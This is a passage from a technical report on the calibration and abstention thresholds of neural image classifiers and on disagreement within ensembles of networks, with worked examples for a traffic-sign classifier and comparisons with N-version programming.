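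Guo and colleagues popularised the method for neural networks and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether the probabilities assigned to yes-or-no events "vary too much" or too little.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2026

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed that this no longer held for the larger networks of 2017. A 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer ResNet had an error of 5.5% on ImageNet. Both were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 1.3% and 1.9%. Calibration got worse as Guo's team made networks deeper or wider and as they weakened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, but they did not claim to have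 shown that these changes caused the miscalibration.

Newer designs have complicated the view, standard for some years, that neural networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the 2017 claims using model families that had appeared since then. It found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors.

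Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks broke this pattern by being *underconfident*, meaning that they were right more often than their scores implied. On ImageNet, the convolutional network ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of this difference in ECE, reducing it to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer. The study did not separate the possible causes, which include pre-training on much larger image collections and training techniques that discourage high confidence. One such technique, label smoothing, replaces the target of 1 for the right class with a slightly lower number such as 0.95.

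Misreading an underconfident score is safer than misreading an overconfident one, because an underconfident score overstates the chance of error. But not all current models are underconfident. Gogulapati's ResNet, trained from scratch and reported in 2026, was still overconfident, with an ECE of 4.9%. On a sample of 1,000 images, its average MSP was 0.981 and its accuracy was 92.4%.

Pre-training generally improves calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the researchers used.

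Calibration also depends on the subject of the images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. On all four tasks the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers, the reverse of the ImageNet comparison above. Temperature scaling also helped less on three of the four tasks.

Vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it with text descriptions of the classes, vary just as widely. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), such a model without task-specific training had an ECE that ranged from 1.6% to 9.1% across ten benchmarks and averaged 4.4%. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared five ways of adapting these models to medical images by tuning the text prompt. Their average ECE ranged from 5.5% to 18.6%, and the benchmark's own calibration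 method lowered these two figures to 3.7% and 15.4%.

An engineer therefore has to measure a component's calibration on labelled images from its intended use, because the model's accuracy and year don't determine the size or direction of the error. Even that measurement may not hold when the images change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling worked on clean satellite images, but it left one model's ECE at about 40% once the researchers added heavy cloud.

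### Calibrated but useless, miscalibrated but useful

Perfect calibration does not by itself make a score suitable for marking states. A classifier that is right on 9,500 of 10,000 inputs and outputs a confidence of 0.95 every time has an ECE of 0. But a threshold at 0.95 or below accepts every output, and a higher one rejects every output. The score matches the classifier's overall accuracy but does not rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A developer could get the same calibration from any classifier by measuring its accuracy once and attaching that number to every output.

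A second classifier could have the same 9,500 right outputs, each with a confidence of 0.999, and 500 wrong ones, each with a confidence of 0.95. It would be badly miscalibrated, since outputs marked 0.95 would never be right. Someone who took the scores literally would expect about 35 errors in the 10,000 outputs, but there would be 500. Yet a threshold of 0.99 would accept all the right outputs and reject all the wrong ones, so the AUROC would be 1 and the accepted-error rate would be zero.

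The two classifiers differ in ranking quality, which is how well a score places right outputs above wrong ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare the outputs that the score would accept with an equal number of outputs that have the highest true chance of being right. The difference in average accuracy between the two groups is the ranking error. Temperature scaling does little to reduce this error because it rarely changes the order of the scores, and never does when there are only two classes.

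Real classifiers fall between these extremes. If the outputs within each row of the sign classifier's table are treated as ties, its AUROC is about 0.86, well short of perfect separation, although its ECE of 1.1% would be excellent by the standards of any of the studies above.

Changing a score can also improve its calibration while worsening its ranking of errors. Gogulapati fitted one formula that estimated the chance of error from the MSP and the entropy, and a second that added the distance between the image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. The second formula lowered the ECE from 2.6% to 1.9%, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Gogulapati gives little weight to the calibration gain, which rests on few errors, but the loss in ranking was far larger than chance variation among test images would explain. A team that selected its score by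 ECE would have chosen the worse one for abstention.

The property that matters depends on how the engineer uses the score. A threshold requires only that the score rank predictions well. The score need not be an accurate probability, because the developers use labelled images to count the errors on each side of the threshold and enter those frequencies in the fault tree. The accepted-error rate of 1% came from such a count, and it would be the same if every MSP and the threshold were squared.

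Scores need to be calibrated when they are used as probabilities in a calculation. For example, a system might multiply the error chances of successive images, or keep a set of signs, such as {stop, yield}, whose probabilities add up to 0.9. An analyst might also estimate the accepted-error rate without labels, by adding up 1 − MSP over the accepted outputs and dividing by the total number of inputs. For the sign classifier this gives 0.87% instead of 1%. For the second imaginary classifier it gives about 0.1% when the true rate is zero, so the estimate can be wrong even when the threshold works perfectly.

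## Abstention and the error rate of accepted outputs

The sign classifier rejects every output whose MSP is below 0.9, but nothing so far has justified choosing 0.9 over another threshold. A higher threshold would reject more errors but also more correct readings. An engineer can choose the threshold by assigning a penalty to each rejection, or by setting a limit on the error rate and rejecting as few outputs as that limit permits.

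### A price on each rejection

The pricing rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 are among the earliest on classifiers that may refuse to answer, according to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Chow assumed that the probabilities of all inputs and classes are known. Suppose a wrong output costs 1, a right output costs nothing and a rejection costs d. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most probable class for input x. If the classifier outputs that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so accepting the output has an expected cost of 1 − p(x). Rejecting it costs d. Rejection is therefore cheaper exactly when

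$$1 - p(x) > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p(x) < 1 - d$$

If "stop" has a probability of 0.84 and a wrong output has a loss of 1, accepting "stop" has an expected loss of 0.16. The rule rejects it if the loss for a rejection is 0.1 and accepts it if that loss is 0.2. With K classes, the highest class probability p(x) is at least 1/K, so with three classes the rule never rejects an output if the loss for a rejection is more than 2/3.

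The car's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to d = 0.1, which treats ten rejections as equal in harm to one wrong reading. With that weighting, the 100 accepted errors and 1,300 rejections do as much harm as 230 wrong readings, compared with 500 if the car accepted every output. The two policies are equally harmful at d = 0.31, the error rate among the rejected outputs. If d is higher than that, perhaps because the fallback uses an old map, the car does better with no threshold.

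Chow's rule needs the true probability p(x), and the MSP can replace it only if the classifier is calibrated. Only 55% of the sign classifier's outputs with an MSP between 0.6 and 0.7 are correct. With d = 0.4 the rule's threshold is 0.6, so the car accepts these outputs at an average loss of 0.45 each, although the loss from rejecting them would be only 0.4.

It is also hard to decide how much worse a wrong decision is than an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of weighing an autopilot's wrong decision against its disengagement. They prefer to fix a target error rate for accepted outputs and maximise coverage under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. It suits safety work, where the target often comes from a requirement higher up in the fault tree.

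### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier, and g(x) is the probability that the system accepts the output on input x. With a threshold, g(x) is simply 1 or 0. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, coverage Φ and selective risk R are

$$\Phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)] \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

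The numerator of R is the accepted-error rate. Moving the threshold changes both selective risk and coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots the first against the second for all thresholds. Four points on the sign classifier's curve can be calculated from its table of confidence bins.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
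| 0.7 | 96% | 320 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 200 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 100 | 1.15% | 1.0% |

Raising the confidence threshold from a to b removes the outputs that score between a and b. This lowers the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted outputs, only if the removed outputs were wrong more often than the remaining ones. Doku (2026) proves this condition in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* and calls a band of scores that violates it an inversion zone. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes lower selective risk at a stricter threshold as the general relationship.

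Abstaining more often can make the accepted outputs less reliable. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are for a new type of sign, and all 200 receive an MSP of 0.97 for "no entry". At a threshold of 0.9, the component accepts 8,726 outputs, of which 298 are wrong, so the selective risk is 3.4%. If raising the threshold to 0.96 removes 2,000 accepted outputs, of which 40 are wrong, the new signs all remain and the selective risk rises to 258 in 6,726, or 3.8%. The accepted-error rate, measured over all 10,000 outputs, still falls from 2.98% to 2.58%. A stricter threshold cannot raise this rate because it never adds an accepted error.

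El-Yaniv and Wiener show that a classifier can avoid all errors on the inputs it accepts under two strong assumptions: the input fully determines the right answer, and the family of classifiers under consideration contains a perfect one. Their strategy keeps every classifier in the family that fits the training data and rejects any input on which they disagree. The perfect classifier is among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be right. For a finite family, they prove that the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows. No such guarantee holds in general for infinite families. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, some distributions of inputs force the strategy to reject everything. The assumption that the input determines the answer also fails for inputs such as a half-hidden speed limit sign, so an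 analyst has no basis for defining a "nominal" state with an error rate of zero.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The true selective risk may be higher than the measured 1.15%, which comes from a finite sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose a threshold so that the true selective risk exceeds a target r* with probability at most δ. They start from a trained classifier, any confidence score and m labelled images that the classifier was not trained on.

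1. Sort the labelled images by score.
2. Use the score of the middle image as a trial threshold. Count the n images that pass it and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk from n and k.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway into the remaining images on that side. Otherwise try a higher one in the same way.
5. Stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up, and output the last threshold together with its bound.

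The bound b in step 3 is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n accepted images if the true error rate is b. This probability falls as b rises, so the procedure raises b until the probability is very small and treats any higher error rate as ruled out. With 5,000 labelled images, the procedure tries 13 thresholds, any of which could pass by chance, so it divides δ by 13.

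When the accepted images contain no errors, the left side of the formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ. For 500 accepted images without an error and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1.4% for a single threshold and 1.9% when δ is divided by 13. If a fault tree permits an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ among accepted outputs, developers would need about 15,000 accepted images without an error to support that rate at 95% confidence, even for one threshold fixed in advance.

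Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001 and the MSP as the score. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network with 93.5% accuracy met a 1% target at 78.6% coverage, with a selective risk of 0.92% on separate test images. The selective risk on test images stayed below the calculated bound in every experiment they report. But a low target reduces coverage much more on some tasks than on others. For a 2% target, coverage was 84.7% on CIFAR-10, 21.3% on CIFAR-100 and, with a 50-layer ResNet, 25.9% on ImageNet.

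The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because the bound depends only on the counts. A score that ranks errors badly leads to low coverage or a final bound far from the target, so the procedure reports the bound. *Learn then Test* (2021) applies the same exact binomial calculation to selective classification on ImageNet.

The essential assumption is that the labelled images and the images in operation are independent draws from one distribution. Fog or a new type of sign in operation violates this assumption. So does taking the labelled images from a few video sequences, because 5,000 frames may show only 200 different signs. The formula would still treat the frames as 5,000 independent samples, and the bound would be far too low.

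### What a certified threshold let through

Gogulapati recently tested such a guarantee on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. To certify a threshold, Gogulapati fixed 21 candidate thresholds in advance for each of five scores and combined them with three sizes of labelled set, which made 315 rules. The same binomial bound had to hold for all 315 rules at once with 95% confidence, so each rule was allowed a 315th of the 5% chance of failure. Of the rules whose bound was at or below the target, the procedure picked the one that accepted the most labelled images.

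With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, the entropy rule accepted predictions for 846 of the images, and 15 of those predictions were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8%, and the upper bound was 4.03%. On the test images, the rule accepted 8,482 predictions (84.82%), of which 174 were wrong, a selective risk of 2.05%. This is well below the target, mainly because a bound that covers 315 rules at once is conservative.

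The classifier made 708 errors, and 174 of them (24.6%) are in the accepted state, where the system treats them exactly like the 8,308 correct outputs. The rejected state holds the other 534 errors and 984 correct outputs. Gogulapati also reports the number of errors accepted using entropy at other coverages, and the last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Accepted-error rate | Share of all errors accepted |
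|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 0.43% | 6% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 0.98% | 14% |
| 84.82% | 174 | 2.05% | 1.74% | 25% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 2.81% | 40% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 7.08% | 100% |

Fewer labels also lower the coverage. With 500 labelled images, the certified entropy rule accepted 80.6% of the test images, and with 250 it accepted 70.8%. The score that added the distance between internal representations could not be certified at the 5% target with 250 images, so it would reject every input. That score also did worst on the most trusted outputs, with 34 errors in its top 5,000, compared with 8 for entropy.

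These figures come from one training run on small photographs, and Gogulapati tested no corrupted or shifted images. The certificate therefore applies to clean images from the same source and does not cover conditions such as fog.

### Why a risk model needs the accepted-error rate

Selective risk counts errors only among accepted outputs, so it does not measure how many errors the threshold caught. A classifier that errs on 2.1% of inputs and rejects almost none can have a selective risk of 2.05%, and so can one that errs on 40% and rejects most inputs. In Gogulapati's test with a 10% target, the classifier's error rate was already 7.08% without any abstention. The certified entropy rule lowered the selective risk to 4.45% but still accepted 418 of the 708 errors, or 59%.

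For the 5% target, the AND gate multiplies the probability of a wrong output (0.0708) by the probability that a wrong output passes the threshold (0.246), which gives an accepted-error rate of 1.74%. As a safeguard, the threshold fails to stop about one wrong output in four, while the valve in Jahanian's protective system fails on about one demand in 150.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider selective risk the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. For the system as a whole, they use the accepted-error rate, which they call generalized risk.

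A certified bound on selective risk also bounds the accepted-error rate, which can never exceed selective risk. An analyst could enter Gogulapati's bound of 4.03% in the model as a cautious value. Applying the same formula to 15 accepted errors among all 1,000 labelled images gives a tighter bound of about 3.4%. The observed 1.74% is the better estimate, but it includes no margin for sampling error. Whichever figure is used, the model should also include coverage, because a classifier that refuses every input has an accepted-error rate of zero but is useless.

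Researchers who compare scores often want one number for all thresholds. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverages. Traub and colleagues propose to average the accepted-error rate instead and call the result the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). They derive a formula for it from accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

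The second term remains even if the score ranks every right output above every wrong one. For Gogulapati's classifier with entropy as the score, an accuracy of 0.9292 and an AUROC of 0.9233 give an AUGRC of 0.76%. At the same accuracy, a random score would give 3.5% and a perfect one 0.25%. The sign classifier, with an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.86, has an AUGRC of 0.78%. It makes fewer errors than Gogulapati's network, but its score separates them less well from correct outputs, so on average it accepts about as many errors.

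The AURC gives much more weight to errors at the top of the ranking than the AUGRC does. If only the most trusted of 10,000 outputs is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when one output is accepted, 50% when two are, and 33% when three are. This error adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking would. It adds only twice as much to the AUGRC, because the top error is accepted at every possible threshold and the middle error at half of them.

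Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC because the other method made a few errors at very high confidence. These errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Confident errors don't need extra weight, even though no threshold catches them, because every accepted error counts once at the threshold the car uses, whatever its confidence score. AUGRC therefore helps to choose a confidence score, and the fault tree then uses the accepted-error rate at the chosen threshold, since an average would include thresholds that nobody would set. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range when some coverages are ruled out.

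### The gap to a perfect ranking

How much better could abstention be with the same classifier? Rabanser and Papernot measure the distance to a score that accepts all right outputs before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the coverage is c, the accepted outputs would then have an accuracy of

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

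The selective classification gap Δ(c) is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy of the accepted outputs. Gogulapati's coverage of 84.82% is below the accuracy of 92.92%, so the ideal is 100% and the gap equals the selective risk of 2.05%. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

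The Bayes term is the noise in the accepted inputs, such as when a sign is so well hidden that its number can only be guessed. The approximation term is meant to capture how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on the inputs it accepts. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. The statistical term comes from the finite test set of n images and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The last term covers practical imperfections, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift, but also threshold-setting errors and tied scores.

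As printed, the approximation term does not measure what it is meant to. For two classes, it averages the difference between the probability that the output is right and the probability that the true class is 1. These are the same whenever the classifier outputs 1, so the term is zero even if most such outputs are wrong. Suppose every input belongs to class 0 with probability 0.7 and the classifier always outputs 1. Its accuracy is 0.3, and at a coverage of 0.3 the gap is 0.7. The Bayes term is 0.3 and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so the printed bound is too small. If the approximation term instead measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls below the best classifier's, it is 0.4 and the terms sum to 0.7. Rabanser and Papernot also concede that the terms interact, since a better model often improves the ranking too. The decomposition is therefore more useful as a list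 of causes to investigate than as a way to assign each error to a single cause.

The experiments vary the causes of the gap one at a time. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, adding noise lowered the accuracy of accepted outputs, and replacing a small neural network with a simpler linear model widened the gap. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, a small network had a larger gap than an 18-layer or 50-layer ResNet. At a given coverage, accuracy was lowest on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about most.

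Recalibrating a classifier already in service does not change which inputs it accepts at a given coverage if the correction preserves the order of the scores. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from score to accuracy, is one such correction. Histogram binning can make the selection worse because it replaces all scores in an interval with one value, so the system can only choose at random among the tied outputs.

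Temperature scaling rarely changes the order of inputs, but Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which it does, with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At a temperature of 1 the MSPs are 0.576 and 0.512, and at 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input then ranks higher. Such swaps happen only when the logits are finely matched. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of all three networks but left their gaps largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reorders the outputs.

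Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for remaining ranking error. Developers train a second model to predict which outputs are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own score does, the score does not reflect all the available information.

### Classes and groups behind the average

A single accepted-error rate can hide poor performance on one class. Gogulapati's network recognised 97.1% of the automobiles in the test set but only 83.7% of the cats. If a quarter of the errors in each class had passed the threshold, as a quarter did overall, the accepted-error rate would be 4.0% for cats and 0.7% for automobiles. Gogulapati does not report accepted errors by class, so the actual rates may be higher or lower.

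An error rate averaged over all signs is a poor guide to the chance of driving through a stop sign. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 signs are stop signs and account for 20 of the 100 accepted errors. The accepted-error rate is then 1% overall but 10% for stop signs, and a fault tree for collisions at junctions needs the stop-sign rate.

Developers can build this requirement into the abstention rule. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) does so for two classes. The method learns one region of inputs that may belong to class 0 and another for class 1, and the classifier abstains where the regions overlap. Each region must contain nearly all inputs of its class, and the overlap must be as small as possible. An input of class 1 counts as an error only if it falls outside the region for class 1, so an abstention is not an error. The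 constraint limits the accepted-error rate within each class.

Limiting the error rate of each class separately requires enough labelled examples of the rarest class. In Kalan and colleagues' theory, the slack in each constraint is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples of that class. If only 200 of 10,000 labelled signs are stop signs, the other 9,800 do not help to establish the error rate for stop signs. Even if the classifier made no accepted error on those 200, the 95% binomial upper bound on that rate would be 1.5%. Kalan and colleagues also prove that in some cases a fixed rule that keeps both errors strictly below their limits must abstain on every input, even when the best rule that just meets the limits never has to abstain.

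Abstention can harm a group of inputs while helping on average. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may reject some groups far more often than others and so widen existing differences. They credit Jones and colleagues with observing this risk in 2021. The sign classifier's totals are compatible with this pattern. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs come from night driving and the counts are as follows.

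| | Outputs | Errors | Accepted | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 400 | 8,400 | 60 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Night | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 40 | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 8,700 | 100 | 1.15% | 1.0% |

At night the car rejects 70% of readings. Of those it accepts, 13.3% are wrong, compared with 10% of all night readings. The confidence score therefore tends to be higher for errors than for correct outputs at night. The selective risk for the whole set, 1.15%, does not show this. A certificate computed on the whole set would still hold, because it limits only the overall error rate of accepted readings.

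An analyst can avoid this by measuring day and night separately, as uncertainty wrappers do for different operating conditions. But the labelled set then needs enough errors from each condition, and the binomial bound is much wider for 300 accepted night readings than for 8,400 accepted day readings.

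## Disagreement among the members of an ensemble

The sign classifier's MSP comes from one network, so it can't show whether another network, trained just as carefully on the same images, would have classified the sign differently. An ensemble runs several networks on every image and compares their outputs.

### Building an ensemble and measuring disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images for the same task. Each network starts with different random weights and usually receives the images in a different random order. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from these starting values, so the members end up with different weights and, on some images, different outputs. The ensemble's output is the average of the members' softmax probabilities. The idea dates from 1990, when Hansen and Salamon showed that committees of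 neural networks outperform their individual members, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026).

Ensembles are usually small. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) recounts that in the 2017 experiments that introduced the modern version, five networks did much better than one, and using more than ten added little. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested every possible sub-ensemble of eight networks for tabular data and also found that the gains levelled off.

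There are two common measures of disagreement on one input. The simpler one is the share of members that dissent, meaning that their class differs from the ensemble's output. The other is the mutual information, which splits the entropy of the averaged probabilities into two parts. If p_m is the vector of class probabilities from member m and p̄ is the average over M members, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

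The left side is the total entropy, the sum on the right is the average entropy of the members, and the remainder I is the mutual information. The mutual information is zero when all members output the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more.

Suppose four members read a speed limit sign that can only be 30 or 80.

| | Members' probabilities for "30" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Share dissenting |
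|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure of different classes | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 1/2 |
| Sure of the same class | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same total entropy, and the ensemble's MSP is about 0.5 in both. In the first case, every member is uncertain, as a person would be if a branch hid half the sign. In the second, each member is almost certain, but which limit it reads depends only on the random start of its training. The mutual information differs between the two cases, so it seems to offer a way to tell an ambiguous image from a gap in what the classifier has learned.

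The share of dissenting members does not reliably distinguish an ensemble whose members are undecided from one whose members confidently disagree. If the four undecided members had output 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, half of them would dissent, although the mutual information would be only 0.0002.

### From disagreement to a degraded state

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* states that networks with different random starts settle into different solutions, so their disagreement reflects what the training data leave undecided. The case for using disagreement as a reliability state rests on this idea. It also requires that the members make different errors and that they disagree on exactly the hard inputs. If both conditions hold, agreement signals a correct output, and an engineer can call a unanimous output nominal and a split one degraded.

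The resulting states are readable, because the car can determine them from the members' outputs alone. How useful they are depends on how often the members make the same mistake.

If five members each err on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong at once is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%. All five would be wrong on about three inputs in ten million. An analyst could put the five members under an AND gate, multiply, and obtain a very low failure probability.

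### How many errors the members share

Measurements on real networks show that their errors are not independent. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 18-layer ResNets on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and, in one experiment, varied only the starting weights. Those networks misclassified 33.7% of test images on average, and two of them gave different classes on 30.7%.

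These two figures give a minimum for the errors that two networks share. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so exactly one is wrong on at most 30.7% of images. Their error rates add up to 67.4%, which counts twice every image that both get wrong. Both are therefore wrong on at least (67.4 − 30.7)/2, or about 18.4%, of images, compared with 11.4% if their errors were independent. When one network errs, the other errs on the same image at least 54% of the time, compared with 34% under independence.

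Training the networks on different data hardly reduces the errors they share. When Jiang and colleagues trained the two networks on separate sets of images and from different starting weights, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%, so each network still misclassified at least 48% of the images that the other got wrong. Much of this overlap must arise because some images are hard for any network of this kind.

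The errors of accurate networks depart much further from independence. In most of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When the two rates are equal, each network shares at least half of its errors with the other. Two networks that each err on 5% of inputs would then both be wrong on at least 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

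This also sets a minimum on how often a majority of the five-member ensemble is wrong. Let N be the number of members that are wrong on an image. There are 20 ordered pairs of members, so the average of N(N − 1) is at least 20 × 0.025, or 0.5. The average of N is 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Subtracting the second average from the first shows that the average of N(N − 2) is at least 0.25. N(N − 2) is zero or negative when two or fewer members are wrong, and its largest value is 15, when all five are wrong. At least three members must therefore be wrong on at least 0.25/15, or 1.7%, of the images. This minimum holds at these error rates whatever the pattern of shared errors, and it is about 14 times the 0.12% calculated for independent errors.

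In the experiment with different starting weights, outputs were still wrong less often when two networks agreed than when they disagreed. The networks agreed on 69.3% of the images. The published figures don't show how often two wrong networks chose the same wrong class, but they put the error rate among agreed outputs between 4% and 26%. When two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 50%. "Agreed" can't serve as a nominal state with a failure probability of zero, because the networks sometimes make the same error.

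New kinds of input could make this worse. None of the five members saw the city's new sign in training, and if it resembles "no entry" closely enough, all five may output that class with high confidence, as in the last row of the table. The mutual information would then be zero. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) similarly warns that, in networks that replace engineering simulations, highly correlated members produce a narrow spread even when the prediction they share is wrong. It adds that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare the input with the training data.

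Developers who measure shared errors need labelled images that no member has trained on. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline brain tumours in scans, therefore trained three members on one fixed split of the data. It did not use its five-fold ensemble for this measurement because each case held out from one member appears in the training data of the others.

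### The same problem in independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority output is taken as correct. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

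Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

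The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Two programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected under independence.

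The causes were shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson estimate that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

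Knight and Leveson limit their result to this one application. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would imply, not that it is useless. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Observed joint failures were about ten times the expected number, which happens to match the ratio for two networks with 5% error, although the causes differ. Ensemble members also have more in common than the students' programs did, since they share an architecture, a training procedure and usually all their training images and labels.

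Proving that a particular pair of networks errs independently is impractical when the networks are highly reliable. If each network errs once in 10,000 inputs, independence predicts a joint error once in 100 million. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 million labelled images without a single joint error. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for program versions in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

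### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two networks disagree about as often as a single network errs, so an operator could estimate the error rate by running both on unlabelled images and counting disagreements. Jiang and colleagues proposed this after comparing many pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. When the paired networks had the same training data but different random starts or image orders, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

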